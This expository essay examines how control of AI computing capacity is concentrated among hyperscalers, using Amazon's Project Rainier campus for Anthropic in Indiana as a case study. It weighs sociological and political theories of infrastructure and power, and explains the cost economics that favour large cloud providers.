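# Concentrated control of AI computing infrastructure and its effects on priorities and decisions

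## AI computing capacity and the kinds of control over it

Developing and running advanced AI systems takes very large amounts of computing capacity, or compute. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Most of those chips belong to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets, known as hyperscalers. Frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable AI models, mostly depend on these fleets. Google DeepMind is part of Google and uses its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity.

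People worry that under this arrangement the owners' interests might determine which research questions and uses of AI anyone pursues. They also worry that the owners might make decisions that governments, universities or local residents used to make. Both worries are about control, a word that covers several different powers over the same machines.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, the operations that make up most of an AI model's computation. Nvidia sells the best-known AI chips, its graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium.

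One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so operators wire thousands together into a cluster that can work on a single job. Amazon says it builds its Trainium2 clusters from servers with 16 chips each. Four servers, joined by fast direct cables, form an "UltraServer" whose 64 chips exchange data without external network switches. Another network links UltraServers within and between buildings. Half a million chips would fill about 7,800 UltraServers.

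A data centre is the building that houses these machines and supplies their electricity and cooling. Several data centres on one site make a campus. The whole building draws roughly twice as much power as the chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates from a research group that tracks the AI industry.

Companies use the hardware for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Experiments are trial runs in which researchers test ideas for models. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) includes an estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the training runs that produce released models.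 In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference. Much of the hardware can do any of this work, so someone has to decide how to divide it among these uses.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them says little. Epoch AI therefore converts each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. "Speed" here means 8-bit operations per second, that is, arithmetic on numbers that take up only eight binary digits each. For the H100 the figure is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The conversion is:

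H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of one H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

Amazon's Trainium2 is slower than the H100, so each chip counts as less than one H100 equivalent (H100e). Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) lists 20.8 petaflops (20,800 trillion operations per second) for a server of sixteen chips, which is 1,300 trillion per chip, or about 0.66 of an H100. At that rate, 700,000 Trainium2 chips equal about 460,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is 470,000, based on a chip count that it rounds to 700,000.

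H100e figures use manufacturers' specifications without adjusting for performance in practice. For a chip with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. Two fleets with the same H100e can do different amounts of work because memory, networking and software also matter, and the ranking of two clusters that use different chips can depend on the job. H100e figures are good for showing that one company has several times as much compute as another, but much less useful for ranking companies with similar amounts.

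### Five kinds of control

At least five powers over a body of AI chips are worth keeping apart:

1. Owning the chips. An owner can keep them, sell them, rent them out or borrow against them.
2. Operating the site. The operator keeps the machines running, can see how heavily a customer uses them, and is in a position to switch them off.
3. Holding a contract to use them. A contract gives a renter a claim on capacity for a period, on whatever terms the two sides agreed.
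4. Allocating the capacity. Somebody decides how much goes to each project, product, customer or research group.
5. Permitting or forbidding the whole. A public body can refuse the land, the water or the licence without which there would be nothing to own or allocate.

A company that runs its own models on its own chips in its own building holds the first four kinds of control itself. Often, though, different parties hold them, as in the well-documented case of Amazon's Project Rainier.

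### Project Rainier in Indiana

Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon built around Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to a source cited in Albergotti's *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (2025). The Indiana campus is near New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimated the campus's capacity at about 818,000 H100e, or some 1.25 million chips at 0.66 H100e each, with 1,037 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. These estimates are based on satellite images, regulatory filings and press reports. The two newest buildings account for about a sixth of the total, and Epoch AI counts them as running based on a rule of thumb about how long a building takes to start up once it has a roof.

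Amazon owns the chips and operates the site. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also designs the chip, builds the servers and plans the data centre around them. An operator in this position learns about its customer. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic addressed this in the prospectus it published before listing its shares in 2026. The company warned that its cloud suppliers, who are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and its compute requirements. Anthropic is responding in part with a programme named Anthropic Direct, under which it leases compute at new sites, though outside partners will still find the land and power and manage the buildings.

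Anthropic's own position in Indiana is contractual. In April 2026 it committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technologies, and Amazon announced that Anthropic would in return secure up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, on Trainium2 and later chips. The obligations fall heavily on Anthropic. By Zinner's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic owes at least $110.0 billion through April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

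Other contracts are easier to cancel. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, and after an initial period that ends in early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. From then on, Anthropic is assured of only about three months' use at any time, regardless of the contract's total value.

Amazon decides how much of its fleet to offer Anthropic, and the prospectus lists as a risk that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic decides how to use the chips it rents. Albergotti reported in October 2025 that most Rainier chips ran inference, and that Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs by day, when customers were busier. Anthropic has also built software that assigns jobs to different chips across its suppliers. It may have less control over the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Claude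 through their own cloud services. Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research. They made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

Local government had the power to permit the campus. Indiana's governor announced the project, then planned at $11 billion, in April 2024 (IEDC, *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B*, 2024). The county council still had to agree, and it did so by seven votes to two on 13 August (Data Center Dynamics, *St. Joseph County leaders approve $11bn Amazon data center in Indiana*). Three county bodies approved incentives that would save Amazon about $1.9 billion, according to Inside INdiana Business (*Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*). The campus needed a separate wastewater agreement, which Klosinski, an engineer for the nearby city of South Bend, submitted to that city's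 Board of Public Works in December (*Amazon Data Services, Inc. Wastewater Service Agreement*, 2024).

Local officials were deciding about a building project. The terms reported in the local press covered taxes, fees and jobs (at least 400, according to ABC57's *County Council passes Amazon development agreement 7-2*), but not what anyone would run on the chips. The council can also refuse projects, as it did in December 2025 when it turned down another developer who wanted to put fourteen buildings on a 1,000-acre site in the same area. *Council denies rezoning for data center near New Carlisle* (Parrott, 2025) describes an eight-hour meeting that ended at about four in the morning, after a costly publicity campaign in the project's favour. Amy Drake, one of the two members who had voted against Amazon in 2024, was in the majority this time.

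Amazon owns and operates the campus, Anthropic holds the contract and makes most of the day-to-day allocation decisions, and local public bodies had the power to stop the project. The two companies' roles are somewhat harder to separate because Amazon also sells Anthropic's models, competes with them and holds shares in the company. Amazon's agreements cap its stake at 12 percent, but Zinner notes that Amazon can waive the cap.

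### Three claims about concentration

The case for worrying about concentrated compute contains three separate claims:

- Few parties hold control of AI compute.
- That concentration shapes which questions researchers pursue and which uses companies develop.
- It also shifts who decides, moving choices from some people or institutions to others.

Concentrated ownership does not by itself bring the other two kinds of control, because a few owners can rent to many users. An owner who rents chips to anyone who can pay leaves many of the decisions about their use to the customers, and a lot of compute is rented on those terms. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Google has indicated that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The same analysis concludes that the five developers with the most compute together probably used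 less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

Priorities might also be narrow for reasons unrelated to the number of owners. If a hundred firms held equal shares of the world's chips and all pursued the same customers for coding assistants, research with no paying customer would be short of compute, just as it might be under five firms. Because the actual world has both few owners and heavy spending on commercial products, an observer could easily blame concentration for narrow priorities that commercial incentives would have produced anyway.

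Concentrated control of computing can also change research priorities without changing who has the right to decide, or the reverse. A university group that drops an idea because it cannot afford to test it has changed its research question, but it keeps its right to choose. If a supplier acquires the right to cut off a customer and never uses it, the customer's research may carry on as before, but the supplier now has the final say over whether it continues.

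Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Showing that few parties hold control requires separate estimates of who owns the chips and who uses them, since the shares may be quite different. Those estimates would still leave out allocation, which happens mostly inside companies, and permission, which counting chips cannot measure.

To test whether control of compute affects research priorities, it would be useful to see what similar researchers do when their access changes for some outside reason. Comparing organisations that have a lot of compute with those that have little is not enough, because they also differ in money, staff and interests. Records of how a company divides its compute also help, but they do not show what another holder would have chosen in its place.

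Showing that control over decisions has shifted requires knowing who made them before and finding cases in which the parties disagreed and one prevailed. The votes in St. Joseph County are a small piece of such evidence, and they count somewhat against a shift, because the council kept its power to refuse the next data centre after a hyperscaler arrived. The votes do not show whether the council could realistically have refused Amazon. Evidence from open disputes also misses proposals that nobody made because their supporters expected to lose. Political theorists call the ability to keep a matter from coming up for decision agenda-setting power, and its use leaves no vote to count.

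## Sociological and political theories of infrastructure

Sociologists, historians and political scientists have several ideas about where to look for influence that leaves no record. They developed these ideas for laboratories, highways, electricity grids, states, town councils and banks. They agree that shared equipment can affect what people do and who gets to decide, but they disagree about how. Some point to the habits of users or the design of the equipment, others to the age of the system, the rights of its owner or its place in a network. These explanations lead to different expectations about compute, and a few already fit the known facts better than others.

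### Infrastructure and its users

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argued that infrastructure is a relation between equipment and the people who use it, although people usually think of it as a thing, such as pipes, rails or cables. A household's water supply is infrastructure to a cook, who turns on the tap without thinking, but work to the plumber who repairs it. Likewise, Amazon's New Carlisle campus is infrastructure to someone who asks Claude a question and daily work to the engineers who run it, while for the county council it was a building project.

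Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure:

- It sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies.
- It supports a task without anyone having to assemble it afresh each time.
- It reaches beyond a single event or site.
- People come to take it for granted as they join a group that uses it.
- It shapes the group's working habits, and those habits shape it.
- It connects to other tools by way of standards.
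- It grows on an installed base, meaning the equipment and practices already in place, and inherits their strengths and limits.
- People normally notice it only when it breaks down.

Between 1991 and 1995 they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories who studied a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Computer scientists had worked closely with several of these biologists to build them a shared library of genetic maps, research notes and directories. Most of the biologists said they liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many turned to the young World Wide Web instead. A public computing cluster built for researchers could lose them to commercial clouds in the same way. The case also suggests a limit on owners' influence, since the designers built and ran the system but had little control over people who had an alternative.

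For compute, the installed base probably matters most. Star and Ruhleder's examples are optical fibres that run along old railway lines and the QWERTY keyboard, which computers inherited from typewriters. AI researchers similarly have existing code written for Nvidia's chips. If that code keeps them from switching, a rival chip of equal speed and lower price should still win few users. Anthropic counts against a strong version of that claim, because it uses several kinds of chip and has written software to spread jobs among them, but it could afford that work. In most of the worm laboratories, a single "computer person", often a student, ordered the programs and designed the databases. A group like that can hardly rewrite its code for a different chip, so the installed base should constrain small users far more than frontier developers.

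Standards can steer people who have received no instructions. Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, describes inviting a young Dutch researcher to write for a new interdisciplinary journal she helped edit. He was interested, but the journal was not on his department's approved list. The department wanted articles in journals covered by a citation index, which it used to prove to government funders that its research had an impact. To get into the index, a journal had to present testimony from eminent scholars. Together, these requirements made new subjects riskier for researchers who needed funding, even though nobody had forbidden them.

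Units of compute could have the same effect. If a funder awards time by the chip-hour, on chips it selected for their 8-bit speed, the award is of little use to a physicist whose simulation needs 64-bit numbers. The physicist might then change the research question or not apply. To detect this, an investigator would have to compare the projects researchers wanted to do with the ones they proposed.

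Star returned to the properties of infrastructure in a 1999 article. A commentary on that article, *notes on susan leigh stars the ethnography of infrastructure* (2020), uses the Covid-19 pandemic as its example of breakdown. Scholars who could no longer enter a library discovered how much they depended on remote access. If the same held for compute, the public would learn who relies on whose chips mainly from outages, shortages and disputes. So far the record is mixed. Anthropic disclosed its obligations to Amazon without any breakdown, because it was about to list its shares. Residents near New Carlisle noticed data centres when developers asked to build them. That fits the idea of infrastructure as a relation, since the campus was never part of the background to the residents' own work.

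Researchers in media studies, geography and anthropology have applied similar ideas to data centre buildings, in a field now known as critical data centre studies. Mél Hogan's *Data flows and water woes* (2015) examined the water demands of the US National Security Agency's data centre in Utah. Tung-Hui Hu's *A Prehistory of the Cloud* (2015) described how fibre-optic cables came to follow American railway routes. Such studies can show in detail what a data centre takes from a place and who bargained over it. Many focus on a single site, often one where a conflict had already drawn attention, and outside observers cannot see which jobs the chips are running. The field therefore offers more evidence about how data centres get permission to operate than about how their computing power is allocated.

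### Design and authority

A designer may also build a decision into the equipment. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (first published in 1980), Winner (1986) defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people and argued that technologies can be political in two ways. Some designs settle a dispute within a community. Other technologies seem to require a particular form of authority, or at least to suit one very well.

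Winner's best-known example of the first is a story about some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Robert Moses, the official responsible for many of the region's roads and parks, supposedly had them built low so that twelve-foot buses could not pass. That would have kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach. He took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

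Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, concluded that the story about Moses's bridges is false. The evidence for Moses's intention consisted of two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for him and one with a planner who measured the bridges decades later. American park authorities barred buses and trucks from parkways almost everywhere, apparently with one exception, so Moses could hardly have admitted them. Taller bridges would have cost much more. People without cars could also reach Long Island by the existing railway and dense network of ordinary roads.

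Calling Winner's story about Moses's bridges false is probably too strong. The historian Thomas Campanella measured 20 bridges and overpasses on other parkways of the period and compared them with the 20 original ones on Moses's Southern State Parkway. The Southern State's clearances were substantially lower, according to a fact-check quoted in Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021), and Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* gives the usual difference as a foot or more. A ban on buses that applied to all these roads cannot explain why one of them had lower bridges. The measurements do not establish Moses's motive or whether the bridges kept anybody from the beach. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges said that he had never meant his own version to be definitive and that the story's accuracy was not his main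 quarrel with Winner.

Joerges's main objection is that power rarely comes from the form of a built object and mostly comes from control rights, meaning who may legitimately use the object and who may keep others out. His footnotes and asides on Jones Beach support this. Moses vetoed a railway branch to the park, and in 1951 he told the mayor that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to crowded Coney Island instead. A veto or a fare can exclude people regardless of a bridge's height. But a low bridge is a more lasting way to exclude buses than a rule, because a later official can repeal a rule quickly but has to pay to rebuild a bridge.

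Winner has better examples than the bridges. In the 1880s the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. But unskilled workers could run them, and McCormick used them to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. By the time he abandoned the machines three years later, the union was gone.

The mechanical tomato harvester resembles the case of compute more closely, because nobody seems to have planned its political effects. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the plants, shook the tomatoes loose and, in later models, sorted them, all in a single pass. It saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although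 the total harvest had increased. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Researchers also bred tomatoes that were tough enough to survive the machine but less tasty.

The harvester suggests two expectations for AI. First, a method that is worthwhile only at great scale will leave fewer organisations able to practise it, even if its inventors don't intend this. Second, the work will adapt to the equipment, as the tomatoes did. The corresponding idea in AI is the "hardware lottery", in which a research approach succeeds because it suits the available chips. Renting weakens the first expectation somewhat, because a developer that could never buy a cluster may still rent one for a few months. High equipment costs therefore reduce the number of owners more surely than the number of users.

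Winner's second kind of politics concerns technologies tied to particular forms of authority. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which every state that has one must keep under a strict chain of command. He distinguishes technologies that require such an arrangement from those that are only highly compatible with it, as advocates of solar power say it is with local self-government. He also asks whether the arrangement applies only inside the system or to society at large, since a ship at sea may need a single captain even if its country does not need a single ruler.

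A large training run resembles the ship in that thousands of chips work on one job and someone has to schedule them together. This requirement is internal to the system and doesn't determine who owns the chips, who chooses the job or who may forbid construction of the data centre. At Project Rainier, Amazon, Anthropic and local public bodies hold these powers separately, so the technology does not require one organisation to hold them all. Inference needs even less central coordination, because separate computers can serve separate users.

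If control of a cluster changed hands, Winner would expect the new user to end up doing much the same as the old one, because he attributes the effects to the design. Joerges attributes them to control rights, so he would expect the uses to change with the contract. Anthropic already rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, and there is no obvious reason in the hardware why the chips should serve one company's models rather than the other's. This supports Joerges on whose priorities a cluster serves, but it does not settle whether both companies favour the same kinds of model because they use the same chips.

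### Technological momentum

Winner thought that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and that they lose it as they invest money and form habits around the technology. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power systems, developed this idea further in *Technological Momentum* (1994). He sought a position between technological determinism, in which machines drive society, and the view that society shapes its machines. He proposed that a young system is open to outside influence, but that as it grows it acquires trained staff, special-purpose equipment, large structures and an organisation with an interest in keeping it going. From then on, it shapes its surroundings more than they shape it.

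One of Hughes's cases is the German chemical company BASF. Its engineers had learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at very high pressure, and during the First World War the company built large plants to supply nitrogen for explosives. When the war ended, it had expensive equipment and highly specialised staff with too little to do. They turned to other high-pressure processes, first methanol and then petrol made from coal. The coal petrol cost far more than ordinary petrol, and in 1933 IG Farben, the company into which BASF had merged, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. Hughes argued that the firm's commitment to the technology had helped draw it towards the regime.

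AI companies are now accumulating most of what Hughes described. They have specialised engineers, buildings suited to one kind of machine and, in Anthropic's case, payments owed to Amazon until 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. Growth alone cannot confirm his theory of momentum, because companies would also build data centres if customers wanted more AI. A fall in demand would test the theory. Hughes's account implies that owners would then look for new uses for the machines, perhaps from governments, and resist closing them. If they instead wrote off the equipment and moved on, momentum would explain little of their behaviour.

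Chips are also poor at sustaining momentum, because newer models overtake them within a few years, while a dam or a railway lasts for generations. Any lasting momentum is more likely to come from the power connections, buildings, contracts and staff. Hughes thought momentum could be resisted. He cited the American car industry, whose commitment to large, fuel-inefficient cars weakened under the oil shocks and environmental politics of the 1970s.

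### Despotic and infrastructural power

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes a state's freedom to do as it likes from its ability to get things done, a distinction that none of these accounts makes for large organisations. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject but had difficulty reaching those who were far away. A modern democracy can tax almost everyone's wages at source, but its leaders cannot simply seize an opponent's property.

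Despotic and infrastructural power vary independently, which gives Mann four types of state. Feudal states have little of either, and ancient empires have a good deal of despotic power only. Modern democracies have mostly infrastructural power, and authoritarian states such as the Soviet Union have a good deal of both.

It is debatable whether the concept can apply to companies, and Mann's text supports both answers. Infrastructural power depends on techniques such as a division of labour, writing, standard weights and measures, and fast transport, none of which is exclusive to the state. Statistics, for example, began as information for governments, but large corporations later adopted them. A company can therefore acquire at least the logistical side of infrastructural power. A cloud provider can meter its customers' use, bill them and change its service for all of them at once.

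Mann, however, traces the state's independence to its central authority over a whole territory, which companies lack. General Motors, he writes, "does not rule the territory around Detroit"; it rules the assembly of cars and some part of the life chances of its employees, stockholders and consumers. He makes an exception for organisations that take over political functions from a weak state, as feudal lords did when they administered justice and raised troops. Amazon's position in Indiana resembles that of General Motors, since it needed local permission to build. A company would fit the exception if it governed part of a county, for example by deciding who received electricity or water there.

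Applied to companies, then, the concept supports a narrower claim. A cloud provider has extensive reach within its own service, but how much it can do there without negotiating varies among the contracts already public. Amazon has made a multi-year commitment to Anthropic, while SpaceXAI will soon be free to leave at short notice. Mann also observed that modern democracies are strong against individuals and weak groups but feeble against dominant ones. If cloud companies are similar, small customers would have to accept standard terms that let the provider act alone, while large customers could negotiate protections.

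He also shows how the holder of a technique can lose control of it. In Mesopotamia, city-states first used writing to keep accounts, and empires later used it to run their bureaucracies. Once simpler alphabets and parchment came into use, traders and village priests could write too, and the states that had pioneered writing lost their advantage. Knowledge of how to train AI models could spread in the same way as methods become cheaper, while the capacity to train the largest models stays with those who already have it. A scribe who teaches someone to write keeps the skill, but a chip's owner cannot use capacity that someone else is using.

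*Mann, war, and cyberspace* argues that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives companies and civil society groups ways to contest a state's projects. A government that relies on a company's data centres can make demands of the company, but the company also gains a way to resist them. Concentrated compute might therefore strengthen the state, the company or both, and the number of chips does not show which.

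### Decisions that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz studied how power can keep an issue from being raised at all. Their *Two Faces of Power* (1962) was partly a response to Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, which identified the powerful by recording whose proposals won and whose failed. Bachrach and Baratz objected that people also exercise power when they reinforce values and procedures that limit public debate to issues that do not threaten them. They imagined a discontented professor who resolves, alone in his office, to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear looking disloyal or expect to be in a minority of one. Because he stays silent, the minutes would show no conflict and no winner.

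In later work they called this nondecision-making. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objected that nobody can observe a nondecision or reliably distinguish it from other kinds of inaction. For example, a council may have failed to discuss air pollution because a steel company frightened it, because its voters did not mind the smoke, or because nobody had thought of the subject. The record would look the same in all three cases, so an investigator who already believes in a hidden elite can treat the lack of discussion as proof of one.

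Bachrach and Baratz replied in the same journal, defending nondecision-making as something researchers can study. Their book *Power and Poverty* (1970) had already made this easier by defining a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. An investigator can look for the ways people suppress challenges, which include threatening the challengers, buying them off, or invoking a rule that sends the matter to a committee. They also accepted that where nobody has a grievance, open or hidden, the observer should presume that people agree. This answers much of Debnam's objection, but Bachrach and Baratz's original example, the professor who keeps quiet without prompting, is hard to fit into the new definition.

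Matthew Crenson took another approach in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), comparing cities with similar pollution problems. East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both had dirty air, but East Chicago passed a pollution ordinance in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to Gary's dependence on U.S. Steel, which had built the city and hardly needed to campaign for its interests because officials anticipated its reaction. Comparing the cities gives some idea of what issues people would have raised in different circumstances, which a study of one city where people stayed silent cannot provide. However, other differences between the two cities may also explain the delay.

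By this standard, the lack of any reported term about the use of the New Carlisle chips is weak evidence of a nondecision. A nondecision in the stricter sense requires that someone wanted to raise the subject and met an obstacle. Without evidence of such a person, the likelier explanation is that county councils do not usually ask what goes on inside a building. Better evidence would be a finding that organisations dependent on one supplier never proposed, say, stricter rules for cloud companies, while comparable independent organisations did.

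### Chokepoints

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that many global networks develop a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every inmate. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

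SWIFT, the Belgian organisation through which banks exchange payment messages, illustrates both surveillance and exclusion. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Farrell and Newman argue that a state's ability to use a hub in these ways depends on its laws and agencies as well as the hub's location. The United States, for example, could collect large amounts of internet traffic from companies on its territory but had no comparable legal means of cutting countries off from the internet.

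Their theory is about governments that act through companies, so it applies most directly to states with authority over chip makers and cloud providers. With some care, one can extend it to the companies themselves. Anthropic's warning that its suppliers may gain insight into its business describes a small panopticon effect. A chokepoint effect requires that the customer have no good alternative to the supplier. Anthropic has several suppliers, so losing one would hurt it but might not stop its work if the others had spare capacity. A university laboratory with all its data and code at one provider might have no such alternative, even though the market offers both customers the same choice of providers.

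The theory therefore suggests that a supplier's power depends less on its market share than on how hard it is for customers to switch. A supplier with a fifth of the market could be a chokepoint for customers whose software runs only on its chips, while one with half the market might have little power over customers who can leave within a week.

### Observations that would test the theories

A theory compatible with every observation would be of little use. For each theory, the table gives one observation that would support it and one that would count against it.

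| Explanation | Supporting observation | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base | Small research groups keep their usual chips when others are as fast and cheaper | Small groups switch as readily as frontier developers |
| Design of the equipment | Research narrows towards methods that suit the chips, whoever controls them | The mix of methods stays the same after a major change in hardware |
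| Control rights | Uses of a cluster change when its contract or owner changes | A new holder with different aims runs much the same work |
| Momentum | After demand falls, owners seek new uses and public support for their sites | Owners close or sell the sites about as quickly as they built them |
| Infrastructural power | Providers impose new terms on small customers and negotiate with large ones | Small customers regularly block or change a provider's terms |
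| Nondecisions | Dependent organisations avoid issues that comparable independent ones raise | Both raise the same issues equally often |
| Chokepoints | Customers with no alternative supplier make larger concessions in a dispute | Concessions are unrelated to the cost of switching |

Research may drift towards methods that the available hardware favours without the hardware causing the drift. Chip designers study the programs that customers already run and build chips to suit them, so popular methods and suitable hardware would appear together even if the hardware had no influence on researchers. Star and Ruhleder would expect this pattern, since they hold that infrastructure and working habits shape each other. If researchers who gained access to a new chip by luck then moved towards the methods it favours, while similar researchers without it did not, the hardware would be the more likely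 cause. Attributing the drift to concentrated ownership would also require showing that a more varied set of owners would have offered more varied machines.

The other difficult case is when people adapt before anyone orders them to. A start-up might drop a product that would compete with its cloud provider, or a doctoral student might shrink an experiment before applying for computing time. Neither choice leaves a record of a refusal, so researchers would have to look for evidence in earlier drafts, abandoned plans and interviews. They would need evidence from people with a secure alternative as well as from people without one, because everybody trims plans to fit a budget. If start-ups with three possible suppliers dropped competing products as often as those with only one, fear of the supplier would be a poor explanation. If the rates differed, researchers would still need to account for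 the start-ups' size and funding, since a start-up that can afford three suppliers can usually take more risks of other kinds too.

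## Why control of AI computing gathers in few firms

The number of suppliers a start-up can choose from depends largely on the cost of becoming a supplier. This cost is part of the reason that renting out compute favours firms that are already large. The other reasons are more disputed. Some scholars emphasise the history of the cloud companies, while others emphasise their founders or their connections to investors and governments. The companies reply that they compete fiercely.

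### From fixed costs to the next data centre

A company that wants to rent out compute has to spend most of the money before its first customer arrives. Amazon spent $11.8 billion on five data centres in Oregon in 2022 (Tan and Thelen, *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, 2026). Data centres for training recent AI models cost even more, because their owners fill them with Nvidia processors at $30,000 to $40,000 each. Much of this spending is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover by leaving the business. In its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority called these sunk costs a substantial barrier to new entrants.

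A high entry price is different from an economy of scale, which means that the average cost of a unit falls as a firm sells more. If a provider has fixed costs F, sells q chip-hours and pays c for each additional one, then:

average cost = F ÷ q + c

Suppose a provider's software, network design and sales staff cost $1 billion a year, and each chip-hour costs another $2 in hardware and power. With about 11,000 chips running all year, it sells roughly 100 million chip-hours, which cost it an average of $12 each. With ten times as many chips the average falls to $3, and with a hundred times as many to $2.10. The $2 includes the chips themselves, because a firm that doubles its fleet has to buy twice as many, so the savings from growth shrink as the firm gets larger. In this example, higher average costs would ruin a small provider, but a very large one would have only a modest advantage over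 a large one.

The CMA found that larger cloud providers have lower average costs. *AI and the Economy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models, which are expensive to train but can serve many users at relatively low extra cost. It concludes that industries that depend on AI tend towards concentration.

Large providers also gain by pooling demand. Customers are busy at different times, so a shared fleet can run closer to full capacity than separate ones. Suppose each customer needs 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far demand usually strays from the average) of 50, and that customers' needs vary independently. A provider that keeps two standard deviations in reserve for n customers needs:

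chips per customer = 100 + (2 × 50) ÷ √n

A single customer needs 200 chips, while a hundred customers sharing a pool need 110 each and ten thousand need 101, so a provider with a hundred such customers gets most of the benefit of pooling. Pooling therefore explains why companies rent, but not why three providers lead the market rather than thirty. It also helps less when customers' demand peaks at the same time, for instance because every AI developer wants more chips for the same new method.

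Shortages favour firms that can commit early. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that large companies can reserve scarce capacity years ahead or finance a project internally. A newcomer willing to pay the same price may still have to wait. Anthropic, as a customer, has similarly reserved capacity through a ten-year commitment to Amazon.

Designing a chip is another fixed cost, and it is worthwhile only for a firm that will install a great many of them. Google introduced its TPUs to run TensorFlow, software it had released in 2015 for building AI models, and could then adapt the chips and the software to each other. Amazon and Microsoft have also designed chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia. A small cloud provider usually has to buy chips from Nvidia or one of Nvidia's few competitors.

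Marciniak describes how these advantages accumulate: compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. The money for the first rounds seems to have come from outside this cycle. AWS took nine years to make a profit, and Google Cloud first reported one in 2023. Their parent companies could wait because retail, advertising and other older businesses covered the losses. Tan and Thelen report that OpenAI took in about $3 billion in 2024 and spent $7 billion, so it needed investors to cover the difference. The cycle therefore depends on funders willing to wait for profits as well as on customers, and a financial bust could interrupt it.

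The best sign that newcomers struggle is the CMA's finding that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. If the market were easy to enter, rivals would have competed those returns away. But the CMA was mostly studying ordinary cloud services. It found that few customers rented AI chips, that those who did were mainly developers of AI models, and that AI had not yet materially changed competition. Its findings are therefore better evidence of how the largest providers became able to afford AI data centres than of conditions in the market for AI compute.

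Other barriers are unrelated to scale. Providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data to another cloud, and different providers' services have incompatible features and interfaces. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider in a year. Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged customers of its own cloud.

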